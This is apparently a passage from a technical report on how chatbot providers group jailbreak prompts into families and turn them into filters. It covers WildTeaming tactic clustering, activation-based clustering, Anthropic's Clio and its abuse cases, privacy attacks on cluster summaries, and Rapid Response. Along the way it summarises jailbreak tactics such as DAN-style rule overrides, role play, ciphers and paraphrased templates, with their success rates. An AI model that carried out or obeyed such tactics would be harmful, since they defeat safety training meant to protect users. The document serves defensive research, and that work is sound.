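A reworded template that has appeared only once looks the same as a one-off attack, but the template still makes sense with a different request in it. For example, "Sailor, which planets have rings?" fits after P4's opening, but P6 has no place for it.

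### Why rewording has become cheap

Rewriting a 400-word template by hand takes patience, and most people who pass one on change only a few words. A language model can rewrite the whole text in seconds and produce a different version every time. Shen and colleagues found that light rewording was enough to get around a fix OpenAI made in late 2023 against known jailbreak prompts.

*WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024), a study of jailbreak tactics in real chat logs, compared the variety of attacks written by its own automatic generator and two earlier ones. Its generator prompts a language model to combine several tactics. Of the earlier two, PAIR uses a language model to propose and revise attacks, and AutoDAN mutates human-written jailbreaks. The scores below are average similarities between the embeddings of successful attacks, given as ranges across the models each generator attacked.

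| Generator | Five attacks on the same request | All attacks, many requests |
|---|---|---|
| Language model combining tactics | 0.72–0.73 | 0.53 |
| PAIR | 0.79–0.80 | 0.53–0.54 |
| AutoDAN | 0.96–0.97 | 0.95–0.97 |

AutoDAN's attacks are so similar to one another that almost any threshold would group them. The paper counted two attacks as different when their similarity was below 0.75, and the average similarity between attacks from its own generator was below that even when they carried the same request.

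The table overstates the problem for plain paraphrase. The paper's generator picked new tactics for each attack instead of rewording one template, so some of its outputs belong in different families. A model that only rewords P1 would probably keep the ship and the know-all character, and its outputs would score higher. Still, a provider can no longer assume that thirty different texts came from thirty people.

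Defenders can use the same tool, as *Rapid Response* did. If a provider adds machine-written variants to its list of known jailbreaks, the next rewording is more likely to resemble one on the list.

### Grouping by described tactic

Another remedy is to compare the prompts' methods instead of their wording. A language model describes each prompt's method in a sentence, and a program embeds and clusters the descriptions. The words "captain", "sailor" and "schooner" then don't affect the comparison, as long as the descriptions leave them out.

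*WILDTEAMING at Scale* did this on two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat.

1. **Collect the prompts.** The researchers took conversations with a single user message in which OpenAI's moderation software had flagged either the message or the reply. To remove plain requests, they sent each message to a model with light safety training and kept those that drew a harmful answer. This left 16,854 prompts.
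2. **Write a starting list.** They read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics.
3. **Describe every prompt.** GPT-4 first restated each prompt as a plain request. It then listed every tactic in the prompt, quoting the passage where each one appeared, and wrote a definition for any tactic that was not among the 35.
4. **Merge the duplicates.** They embedded the definitions and clustered them with a similarity threshold of 0.75. They did not use the names, because tactics with very different names often had the same definition.

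GPT-4 extracted 105,438 tactics, about six per prompt, which formed 5,688 clusters. According to the paper, nobody had systematically documented some of these tactics, such as putting a content warning before the harmful material.

On the sample prompts, the descriptions might look like this.

| Prompt | Possible description |
|---|---|
| P1 | Gives the chatbot a character who answers every question |
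| P4 | Gives the chatbot a character who has a reply for anything |
| P5 | Casts the chatbot in a play as a character with no secrets |
| P6 | Presents the request as an urgent family problem |

P4 now joins P1, a match that counting shared wording could not make. P5 very likely joins them too, which is right only if a family is defined by its tactic. P6 can now join other prompts that appeal to an emergency.

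The clusters in the paper, though, contain tactics rather than prompts. A prompt with six tactics can belong to as many as six clusters, so a provider needs a further rule to group prompts into families. One option is to use the Jaccard similarity of two prompts' tactics, as Timm and colleagues did.

### Wrong and inconsistent descriptions

That comparison works only if the model describes the same method the same way each time. Suppose two prompts use the same six tactics, and matching tactics end up in the same cluster four times out of five. On average 4.8 of the six match, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 4.8/7.2, or 0.67. If matching tactics end up together only half the time, the similarity falls to 0.33, and most thresholds would separate the two prompts even though they use the same method.

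The counts in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* suggest that inconsistency is common. The LMSYS conversations produced 2,526 clusters and the WildChat ones 3,903, but the combined data produced 5,688. If the clusters stayed the same when the researchers combined the data, only about 740 appeared in both. It seems more likely that many clusters hold a description that GPT-4 worded unusually once or twice than that the two groups of users had different habits, though they may have.

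A model may also report tactics that are not there. GPT-4 reported an average of 1.8 tactics per prompt in 500 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public safety training dataset described in the paper as not adversarial enough. Some of the 35 starting definitions make this more likely. One is asking politely, which many ordinary messages do. Another is making a rare harmful request, which is not a method, and its inclusion shows that some plain requests got past the filter.

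The threshold of 0.75 was also too loose in places. One example cluster about commanding the model to behave harmfully contains a definition that begins "Explicitly instructing, without any subtlety" and another about producing harmful content "in disguise". A cluster for playing a rule-breaking character includes threatening the model's existence. Raising the threshold would separate these, but also more of the descriptions that differ only in wording.

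Definitions are short, so a difference of a few words can place them far apart. A provider could reduce this variation by having the model choose from a fixed list and write a new definition only when nothing on the list fits. GPT-4 was also given this instruction, but there were still thousands of clusters.

### Groups too broad to act on

A fixed list has the opposite fault. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other, labeled the attacks its system produced with the 35 starting tactics. GPT-4o was given each original request and the attack made from it, and chose a single dominant tactic.

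| Dominant tactic | Share of attacks |
|---|---|
| Downplaying the request with softer expressions | 29.8% |
| Putting the request in a detailed context | 27.6% |
| Implying the harm without stating it | 24.4% |
| Giving the request a moral justification | 10.7% |
| Using code words or pseudonyms | 6.7% |

Three of the 35 tactics account for 82% of the attacks. The paper reports an entropy of 2.20, a measure of how evenly the attacks are spread over the tactics. If the entropy is in bits, as the shares imply, the attacks were about as varied as if the attacker had used four or five tactics equally often (2^2.20 is about 4.6).

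An attacker may know many more tricks than the number of tactic categories suggests. "Putting the request in a detailed context" describes a courtroom drama, a chemistry lesson and P6 equally well, so that one category could include a hundred distinct templates. An analyst can't tell what to fix from learning that 27.6% of attacks supply some context. Recording only the dominant tactic makes this worse because it discards other details of the prompt that might have distinguished two attacks.

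*Guarding the Guardrails*, published in October 2025, describes a red-teaming challenge in which 48 master's students each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 dialogues by hand with every technique they found, using a scheme of seven families with two finer levels below them.

Goal conflicts, which set the model's instructions against one another, appeared in 45.7% of the dialogues, and impersonation or fiction appeared in 51.0%. The seven families received 2,296 labels in total, or 1.7 per dialogue, so they overlap heavily. DAN belongs to two families because it combines a fictional character with orders to ignore earlier rules. Sorting by family alone would group the 22 DAN dialogues with 674 others in the largest family.

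The finer levels are more useful for analysts. In attacks that combined several techniques, role play occurred 331 times, and 240 of those were the variant in which the chatbot pretends to be another AI. This group is still large, but analysts could read a sample of it and write a rule or collect training examples.

### GPT-5 as a judge

Finer categories help only if a model can assign them, and the same study tested this with GPT-5. The researchers used 91 dialogues, keeping only successful attacks and dropping those aimed at the system's own restrictions or hidden instructions. GPT-5 had two tasks, each with and without the taxonomy in its instructions. The first was to decide whether the user was attempting a jailbreak. The second was to read the dialogue without the chatbot's last reply and name the techniques likely to make the chatbot comply. The second task was scored by recall, the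 share of the human labels that GPT-5 also gave.

| Task | Without the taxonomy | With the taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts recognised | 65.9% | 78.0% |
| Recall of families | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Recall at the second level | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Recall at the third level | 0.17 | 0.23 |

With the taxonomy, GPT-5 caught 13 attempts that it had missed without it, but missed two that it had caught. All 91 dialogues were jailbreaks, so a judge that answered "jailbreak" every time would have scored 100%. The test therefore didn't measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in flagged traffic.

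The lower rows matter more for grouping. Even when given the definitions, GPT-5 named only about a quarter of the families that people had assigned. A provider that grouped these dialogues by GPT-5's labels would have split most families across different tactics, much as grouping by text splits families whose prompts have been reworded.

The task was unusually hard because the dialogues ran over several turns, mostly in Italian, and GPT-5 had to predict which techniques would succeed, not just list those present. Without the taxonomy, it answered in its own words, and the researchers had to match each answer to the nearest category. *SoK* found that a language model's technique labels for single prompt-injection templates agreed well with a person's. The quality of the descriptions probably varies a lot with the kind of attack, so a provider should check a sample by hand before relying on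 them.

### Grouping by the model's internal activations

Unlike a description, which depends on what a second model detects in the text, activations come from the attacked model itself. They are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. If two prompts get around a chatbot's safety training in the same way, their activations may be similar even when their words are not.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tried this with 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests on four open chat models. For each model, they kept only the 12 to 14 types that worked well on it, and then compared the prompts in four steps.

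1. Run the request inside the jailbreak through the model and record the activation at the last token of the instruction, in a middle layer.
2. Run the bare request and record the activation at the same point.
3. Subtract the second from the first: Δa = a_jail − a_base.
4. Plot the differences on the few axes along which they vary most.

Step 3 removes the payload's effect from the activations, similar to cutting the payload out of the text. What remains should reflect the template and not the question about the egg.

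In all four models, prompts of the same type formed clear clusters. Even prompts from GCG, the attack that adds a machine-generated string, clustered, although each request in this test had its own string of gibberish and a comparison of wording would have found almost nothing in common. Nearly all the other types used one fixed text for every request. Those are as easy to group as P1 and P2, and comparing trigrams would also work once the requests were removed. The study did not include a set of prompts like P1, P4 and P7, in which several people put the same template in their own words.

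Jailbreak types with similar methods also grouped together, but this pattern was weaker. In the two versions of Vicuna, jailbreaks that assign an evil character lay close together, as did those that use fiction and those that control the style of the answer. The pattern was less pronounced in Qwen 14B and MPT 7B. An analyst could therefore get clear groups of tactics from one model and unclear groups from another, using the same prompts.

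Ball and colleagues also found that different types have a lot in common. They averaged the differences for each type into one vector, and most pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting one type's vector while the model was answering usually stopped attacks of other types too. With most vectors, fewer than 5% of previously successful attacks still worked, while a random vector of the same size left 57% to 71% working. One countermeasure may therefore protect against several families, but families are harder to tell apart because every successful jailbreak shares part of its signal with the rest. A grouping program could first subtract the average over all types to leave only the differences between them.

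Later studies have mostly used activations to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) plotted the last token's activations for nine categories of attack and concluded that jailbreaks are visible in every layer. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) found that jailbreaks and harmless prompts produce different patterns in models of several designs. In one Llama model whose safety training had been removed, skipping the layers with the strongest jailbreak signal blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts, and the model still behaved normally on 94% of harmless prompts. Neither study shows whether one jailbreak family can be distinguished from another.

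*TERM* looked at separate families, and some overlapped. It also drew the same jailbreaks on four maps, each with a different set of harmless prompts for comparison, and the arrangement changed from map to map. The mapping method, t-SNE, places every point in relation to all the others, so adding harmless prompts such as mathematics problems can move the jailbreaks. *TERM* also did not subtract the bare request, so the subject of the request may have influenced where a prompt appeared on the map.

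A company can read the activations of its own chatbot, but an outside researcher can do so only for models whose internals are public. The method of Ball and colleagues also needs the bare request, so any mistake in separating the payload affects its results, and it requires running the model a second time. When the company replaces the model, it has to run the stored prompts again because the old activations can't be compared with the new ones.

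### One-offs

Tactic descriptions and activations may link a one-off attack to prompts that work the same way, but the rest of the process tends to hide it. HDBSCAN treats anything below its minimum group size as noise, so a jailbreak that one person wrote for one purpose cannot form its own group, however dangerous it is. A minimum group size that a provider sets to protect users' privacy also hides these attacks.

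Searching the noise for attacks is also inefficient. The label "outlier" means only that a text has no close neighbours, so it can apply to a harmless but unusual request, such as a strange poem, as well as to an attack. Suppose 2,000 of a day's flagged messages match nothing, and one in twenty is a jailbreak. An analyst who spends a minute on each message would need more than 33 hours to find the 100 jailbreaks.

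Sorting the outliers before anyone reads them, for instance by how harmful the chatbot's reply was, works better than lowering the minimum family size to one. A minimum of one turns every outlier into a reported family and makes the real families hard to find.

Swapping payloads does not help with P6, because it has no slot for a new payload and the test detects only universal jailbreaks. P6 is still a jailbreak even though it contains no universal template, so a verdict of "no jailbreak" would be wrong.

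A long role-play story can have many near-copies and still be unable to carry a different request, so a provider should record separately whether a prompt matches others and whether it can carry another request.

A different comparison suits a prompt without a template. The language model states the plain request, as GPT-4 did for every prompt in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, and the provider sends that to the chatbot. If the chatbot refuses the plain request but answered the original message, the story around the request got it answered. For P6, the plain request is how long to boil an egg, and the comparison takes one extra query instead of ten. Chatbots don't always give the same answer twice, so a provider would need to repeat the comparison a few times. The restatement must also be faithful, because a model that makes the request sound worse will make an innocent message look like a jailbreak.

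This comparison doesn't find relatives for P6. A provider can look for them by comparing requests instead of templates, since many unrelated one-offs may ask for the same forbidden thing. The payloads removed at the start of the process are well suited to this grouping.

### How common one-offs are

The number of people who share jailbreaks gives little idea of how many jailbreaks are one-offs, which can only be determined by comparing the texts. In Shen and colleagues' 2023 collection, 78.7% of the accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once. Someone who posts a copy of DAN and never returns counts toward the 78.7%, although the prompt belongs to the largest kind of family. The busiest account, with 36 prompts, could in principle have written 36 unrelated ones.

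Public collections probably also understate the number of one-off attacks. People post a jailbreak because others might use it, so they have little reason to post a story that fits only their own request. Such prompts would appear only in a provider's logs.

Small groups can be as dangerous as large ones. Shen and colleagues tested jailbreaks from 11 large communities, along with 129 drawn at random from the other communities. On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the 129 jailbreaks succeeded in 64.4% of attempts on average, compared with 68.5% for those from the large communities. Sixteen of the 129 succeeded more than 95% of the time.

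The gap reversed after OpenAI updated the model in November 2023.

| Prompts tested on GPT-3.5 | Average success, March 2023 version | Average success, November 2023 version | Best prompt, November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the 11 large communities | 68.5% | 10.3% | 47.7% |
| From the remaining communities | 64.4% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Three prompts from the smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time. The updated model refused even a harmless sum placed inside one of the blocked templates, so the researchers suspected a safeguard aimed at jailbreak prompts themselves. If that safeguard worked partly by recognising known prompts, it would cover the widely shared ones best.

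Some of these prompts are not one-offs, since a small community can hold up to eight near-copies, and the model is long out of date. But a provider that reviewed families from largest to smallest would have reached these three last.

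## Grouping inside a live chatbot service

The fullest public account of clustering in a working chatbot service is Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). It explains how a tool of the same name lets staff see how people use Claude without anyone reading individual conversations.

1. **Extract facets.** A facet is one attribute of a conversation. A program counts simple ones, such as the number of messages. For others, a small Claude model reads the conversation and answers a question, such as what the user's overall request is, in at most two sentences and without names or other personal details.
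2. **Embed the answers.** A sentence-embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, turns each answer into 768 numbers.
3. **Cluster them.** K-means sorts the embeddings into clusters, often thousands of them.
4. **Describe each cluster.** A larger Claude model reads 50 answers from the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a short name and a two-sentence description.
5. **Build a hierarchy.** The larger model proposes broader categories, merges duplicates and assigns each cluster to one. It repeats this until a few dozen categories remain at the top.
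6. **Audit for private details.** A model checks every description, and Clio discards any cluster whose description contains private information.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 pays for the first step.

### Requests instead of templates

Clio groups conversations by topic and use, so it does not detect jailbreak families. Its summary of the user's overall request keeps the payload and discards most of the template. For P1, P3, P4, P5 and P6, the summary would be something like "to explain how to boil an egg", while P2's would be about planets. Clio would probably put the one-off P6 in the same cluster as P1 and separate P1 from P2, even though P2 copies P1's template exactly.

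Asking a different question would change the grouping. Tamkin and colleagues mention the possible question "What is the user's prompting style?", and a provider could ask how the user tries to get past the safety rules. The answers would resemble the tactic descriptions in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* and have the same weaknesses.

Anthropic warns outside researchers about some of these weaknesses in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which gives guidance on using the tool, now renamed Anthropic Insights. It says that a model that must name a problem in every conversation will find one, however small. A question about jailbreak methods therefore needs "none" as a possible answer, or ordinary messages will end up in jailbreak families. Differences in how the model words its answers can also split one topic across several clusters, and two runs on the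 same data produce different clusters. An analyst following a family from week to week can't rely on its cluster staying the same.

### Tests on synthetic conversations

To test whether Clio could recover known topics, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages across 20 categories. Clio formed its clusters without seeing the categories, then assigned each cluster to the best-fitting category. It put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

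On a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects in 18 categories, the figure was 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness, which probably affected both the summaries and the test conversations, and partly to overlapping categories. The lower figure is a better guide to flagged traffic. But both tests used broad subjects, such as making illegal drugs, so they don't show whether Clio can separate two templates that contain the same request.

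People also checked Clio's work on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and about 3% of the conversations in an average cluster didn't clearly belong there. The most common fault in the names of flagged-conversation clusters was describing the harm too generically. Anthropic notes that these checks covered only questions about topic, so a question about jailbreak methods would need its own test.

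### Three cases of abuse

Tamkin and colleagues report three cases in which Clio led Anthropic to remove accounts.

The first was a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic and sent from many accounts. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff found the accounts were working together. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, adds that the accounts were automated and used similar prompt structures. The cluster appeared on Clio's map as an "island" away from the popular topics, according to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, which draws on interviews with some of the paper's authors.

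In the second case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to draw Claude into sexually explicit role play, which Anthropic's rules forbid. Of the three cases, this is the closest to a jailbreak family in the text sense, because the accounts shared one template. Anthropic doesn't normally remove an account for a single violation of this kind, and says it removed these because they were coordinated. The shared template was therefore both a way to find the accounts and evidence against them.

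The third case involved people reselling access to Claude. The evidence was heavy traffic from a few accounts, and the paper mentions no shared wording. A reseller's customers presumably ask for many different things, so their prompts may not resemble one another.

According to the paper, simple string matching would have missed several of these attempts because of their formats. The paper doesn't compare Clio with stronger wording methods, such as counting shared n-grams after removing the payload, which might well have caught an identical prompt structure. It is also unclear whether Clio grouped the role-play conversations because of their template. If it grouped them by request, the reason was probably their shared subject, and staff noticed the template when they read the conversations.

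A small team reviewed each suspicious cluster before Anthropic acted. The company does not use Clio's clusters alone to take automatic action against accounts.

### Finding a classifier's mistakes

Anthropic also uses Clio to check the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model score 500,000 randomly sampled conversations from 1 (not concerning) to 5 (extremely concerning). Across clusters, the correlation between the average score and the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

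The disagreements were more useful. Clusters with a high score and few flags suggested that the classifiers were flagging too little. For example, the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role play on sensitive themes. Clusters with many flags and a low score pointed to false alarms, including job seekers' requests for résumé help, security-related programming questions, and combat statistics from the game Dungeons & Dragons.

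This comparison treats the model's scores as correct. They agreed well with human scores on a test of 200 conversations, but if a jailbreak fooled both the model and the classifiers, its cluster would look harmless on both measures.

A provider could do the same with jailbreak families. Suppose 200 conversations contain the same template and the classifier flags 120 of them. The other 80 are probably misses, and they show which edits get past the classifier. But a provider that groups only flagged traffic would never see those 80. To find them, it would have to group some unflagged conversations too, which means processing many more conversations from people who have done nothing wrong.

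### Small groups and rare attacks

Clio's main privacy protection is a minimum cluster size. In ordinary research runs, it discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts, since a description of a tiny group might identify its members. This also removes any attack that only a few people use. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse.

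Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size and the privacy audit when it runs Clio for safety purposes, so small clusters have a chance of reaching a reviewer. It can also trace the results back to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff can see them. A rare attack can still be lost earlier in the process, because k-means puts a lone jailbreak in the nearest cluster, whose description may not mention it.

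Sampling also removes rare attacks. If a run sampled one conversation in every hundred, it would miss a template that people had sent 50 times about 60% of the time. Anthropic never samples traffic from certain customers, including trusted organisations whose agreements bar it from retaining their data.

Tamkin and colleagues do not reveal how many clusters Clio uses. Anyone who knew the number could work out how much coordinated traffic would probably go unnoticed.

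### How much the summaries leak

In Anthropic's own test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the original texts, 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions that analysts see. Two outside studies from 2026 tested this kind of protection.

In *Cliopatra*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran a local copy of Clio on 1,000 public chatbot conversations plus one invented medical conversation, and repeated the test for 100 invented patients. The simulated attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, added specially written conversations to the data, and read the cluster descriptions to learn the diagnosis.

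When Claude models ran the copy, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for a language model guessing from the known facts alone. When Qwen, a family of open models, ran it, the attacker was right for 81%. In a more cautious version, the attacker answered only when a description seemed to reveal the disease. With Claude, it answered for 17% of patients, always correctly, and with Qwen for 65%, nearly always correctly.

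The attack became much less effective as the data grew. With Claude, 100,000 conversations and five known symptoms, it worked on 2% of patients. But Clio's privacy audit did not stop it. In a separate test, Annamalai and colleagues ran the audit on 163 descriptions that had revealed a disease. None failed, and more than half received the highest privacy rating, partly because they contained no names.

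Anthropic considers it possible but extremely difficult for an outsider to plant conversations in a real study, because the outsider would not know the research question or the sampling dates in advance. Annamalai and colleagues reply that participating researchers, and people they know, could have that information. The team did not attack the live system, so the success rate against it is unknown.

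Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from published clusters and failed. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project, because its description repeated distinctive phrases from the project's text. A jailbreak template could show up in the same way, since many unrelated users paste the same words. Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster size substantially and make descriptions less likely to keep such phrases. Both changes would also remove traces of templates from what it publishes.

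*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested a simpler system that summarises a cluster by quoting examples from it. Mehta planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable text in many of 3,000 synthetic conversations. Of the 52 clusters that contained planted text, 50 revealed some of it in their summaries. He then published only clusters with at least 25 conversations and deleted anything that looked like an identifier, which stopped every leak. The deletion rules included patterns matching the planted text, so this result was partly built into the test.

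The protection reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 lost clusters held only about 7% of the planted text, so they were probably small, as a new jailbreak family would be.

Mehta's leak rate doesn't apply to Clio, because Clio writes its own descriptions. The rate matters more for jailbreak grouping, where analysts want to read a template word for word. Cutting the payload before anyone sees the template should remove many of the private details, although a long personal story like P6 has no payload to cut.

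### What companies have published

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* notes that a handful of companies hold most of the data on real AI use. In 2026, Anthropic ran a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the research organisation METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations. The groups received only clusters and totals, which Anthropic has also published.

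Anthropic left most clusters describing misuse in the release but redacted those describing how users got around its safeguards. For all reasons combined, it redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the open-ended clusters in each study. Outsiders can therefore see much of what people tried to get from Claude, but not the methods that a study of jailbreak families would need. The omission is understandable, because describing a working method could help others copy it.

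Annamalai and colleagues outline similar systems at three other companies. OpenAI sorts conversations with classifiers that use fixed lists of labels, and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users. Microsoft summarises and clusters conversations about health in much the same way as Clio. Google removes personal details, then summarises conversations to categorise them. The companies use these systems to study ordinary use, so the descriptions don't show how they group jailbreaks. Classifiers with a fixed list of labels could count jailbreak attempts, but they could not reveal a family missing from the list.

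Even the account of Clio omits most of what an outsider would need to judge how well a provider groups jailbreaks. It doesn't list the families or include figures on how often Anthropic mistakes a variant for a new attack or misses a new one.

### Turning a family into a filter

After confirming a family, a provider can investigate the accounts that use it, as Anthropic did with the role-play network. It can also train its filter to block the template and variants of it that nobody has sent yet. *Rapid Response*, published in November 2024, tested how few examples this takes.

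The study used six attack strategies against three chatbots, each protected by a filter that checked incoming prompts. For each strategy, the defences received one or more successful examples. A language model then summarised the strategy in an example and wrote imitations that asked for other harmful things, with up to 1,000 attempts per strategy. The best of the five defences trained the filter on these imitations together with ordinary prompts.

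| Attacks after training on one example of each strategy | Reduction in success rate |
|---|---|
| New prompts using the same version of the strategy | 99.6% |
| Prompts using a version the defence had not seen | 93.6% |

An unseen version could be worded quite differently. In one strategy, the observed attacks encoded requests in ASCII or a simple letter-shifting cipher, while the unseen version used Morse code. A defence that wrote text patterns to match the observed attacks also did well on the observed version, cutting successful attacks more than fifteenfold, but it lost much more of its advantage on unseen versions.

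Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the best defence only on repeated copies of the observed examples, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time across both kinds of test. With the full set of imitations, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The success rate was roughly 40% lower when the strongest model wrote the imitations than when the weakest did.

After training, the filter refused only slightly more ordinary prompts. The researchers adjusted its threshold to keep refusals close to the original level, and they suspect the result came partly from training on ordinary prompts from the same collection they used for testing.

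The method also assumes that a provider can recognise a harmful answer after the chatbot has given it. If one answer is enough to cause serious harm, a filter trained afterwards cannot prevent that harm.

### If the family is wrong

*Rapid Response* did not test grouping, because the researchers generated the attacks themselves and knew which strategy each one used. A provider has to group the prompts into families itself, and any grouping mistakes carry over into the filter.

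A false split does little harm here. If P4 and P1 are in separate families, the provider generates two overlapping sets of imitations and pays for some unnecessary computing.

Wrongly merging two families can leave one of them unblocked. Suppose P5, the unrelated wizard play, is mistakenly placed in the Captain Marmalade family and an analyst chooses P1 as the example. The imitations will resemble P1, so the filter may still let P5's template through while the provider's records show the family as blocked. The filter's success with unseen versions is only partly reassuring, because the defence was given at least one example of every strategy in the test. Choosing several examples that differ as much as possible would reduce the risk.

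Harmless prompts in a family cause a different problem. Suppose a provider mistakes a group of Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics for a jailbreak family. The model would write hundreds of harmful requests in the style of game statistics, and the filter could learn to block the style itself. The overall refusal rate would barely change. If such conversations make up 0.1% of traffic, blocking all of them would raise the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. A better check would be the refusal rate on the unflagged prompts that most resemble the family.

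Without such a check, the error can reinforce itself, as it can in a detector retrained on its own labels. The new filter would flag more game conversations, and the next round of grouping would add them to the family, so the mistake would look like a spreading attack.
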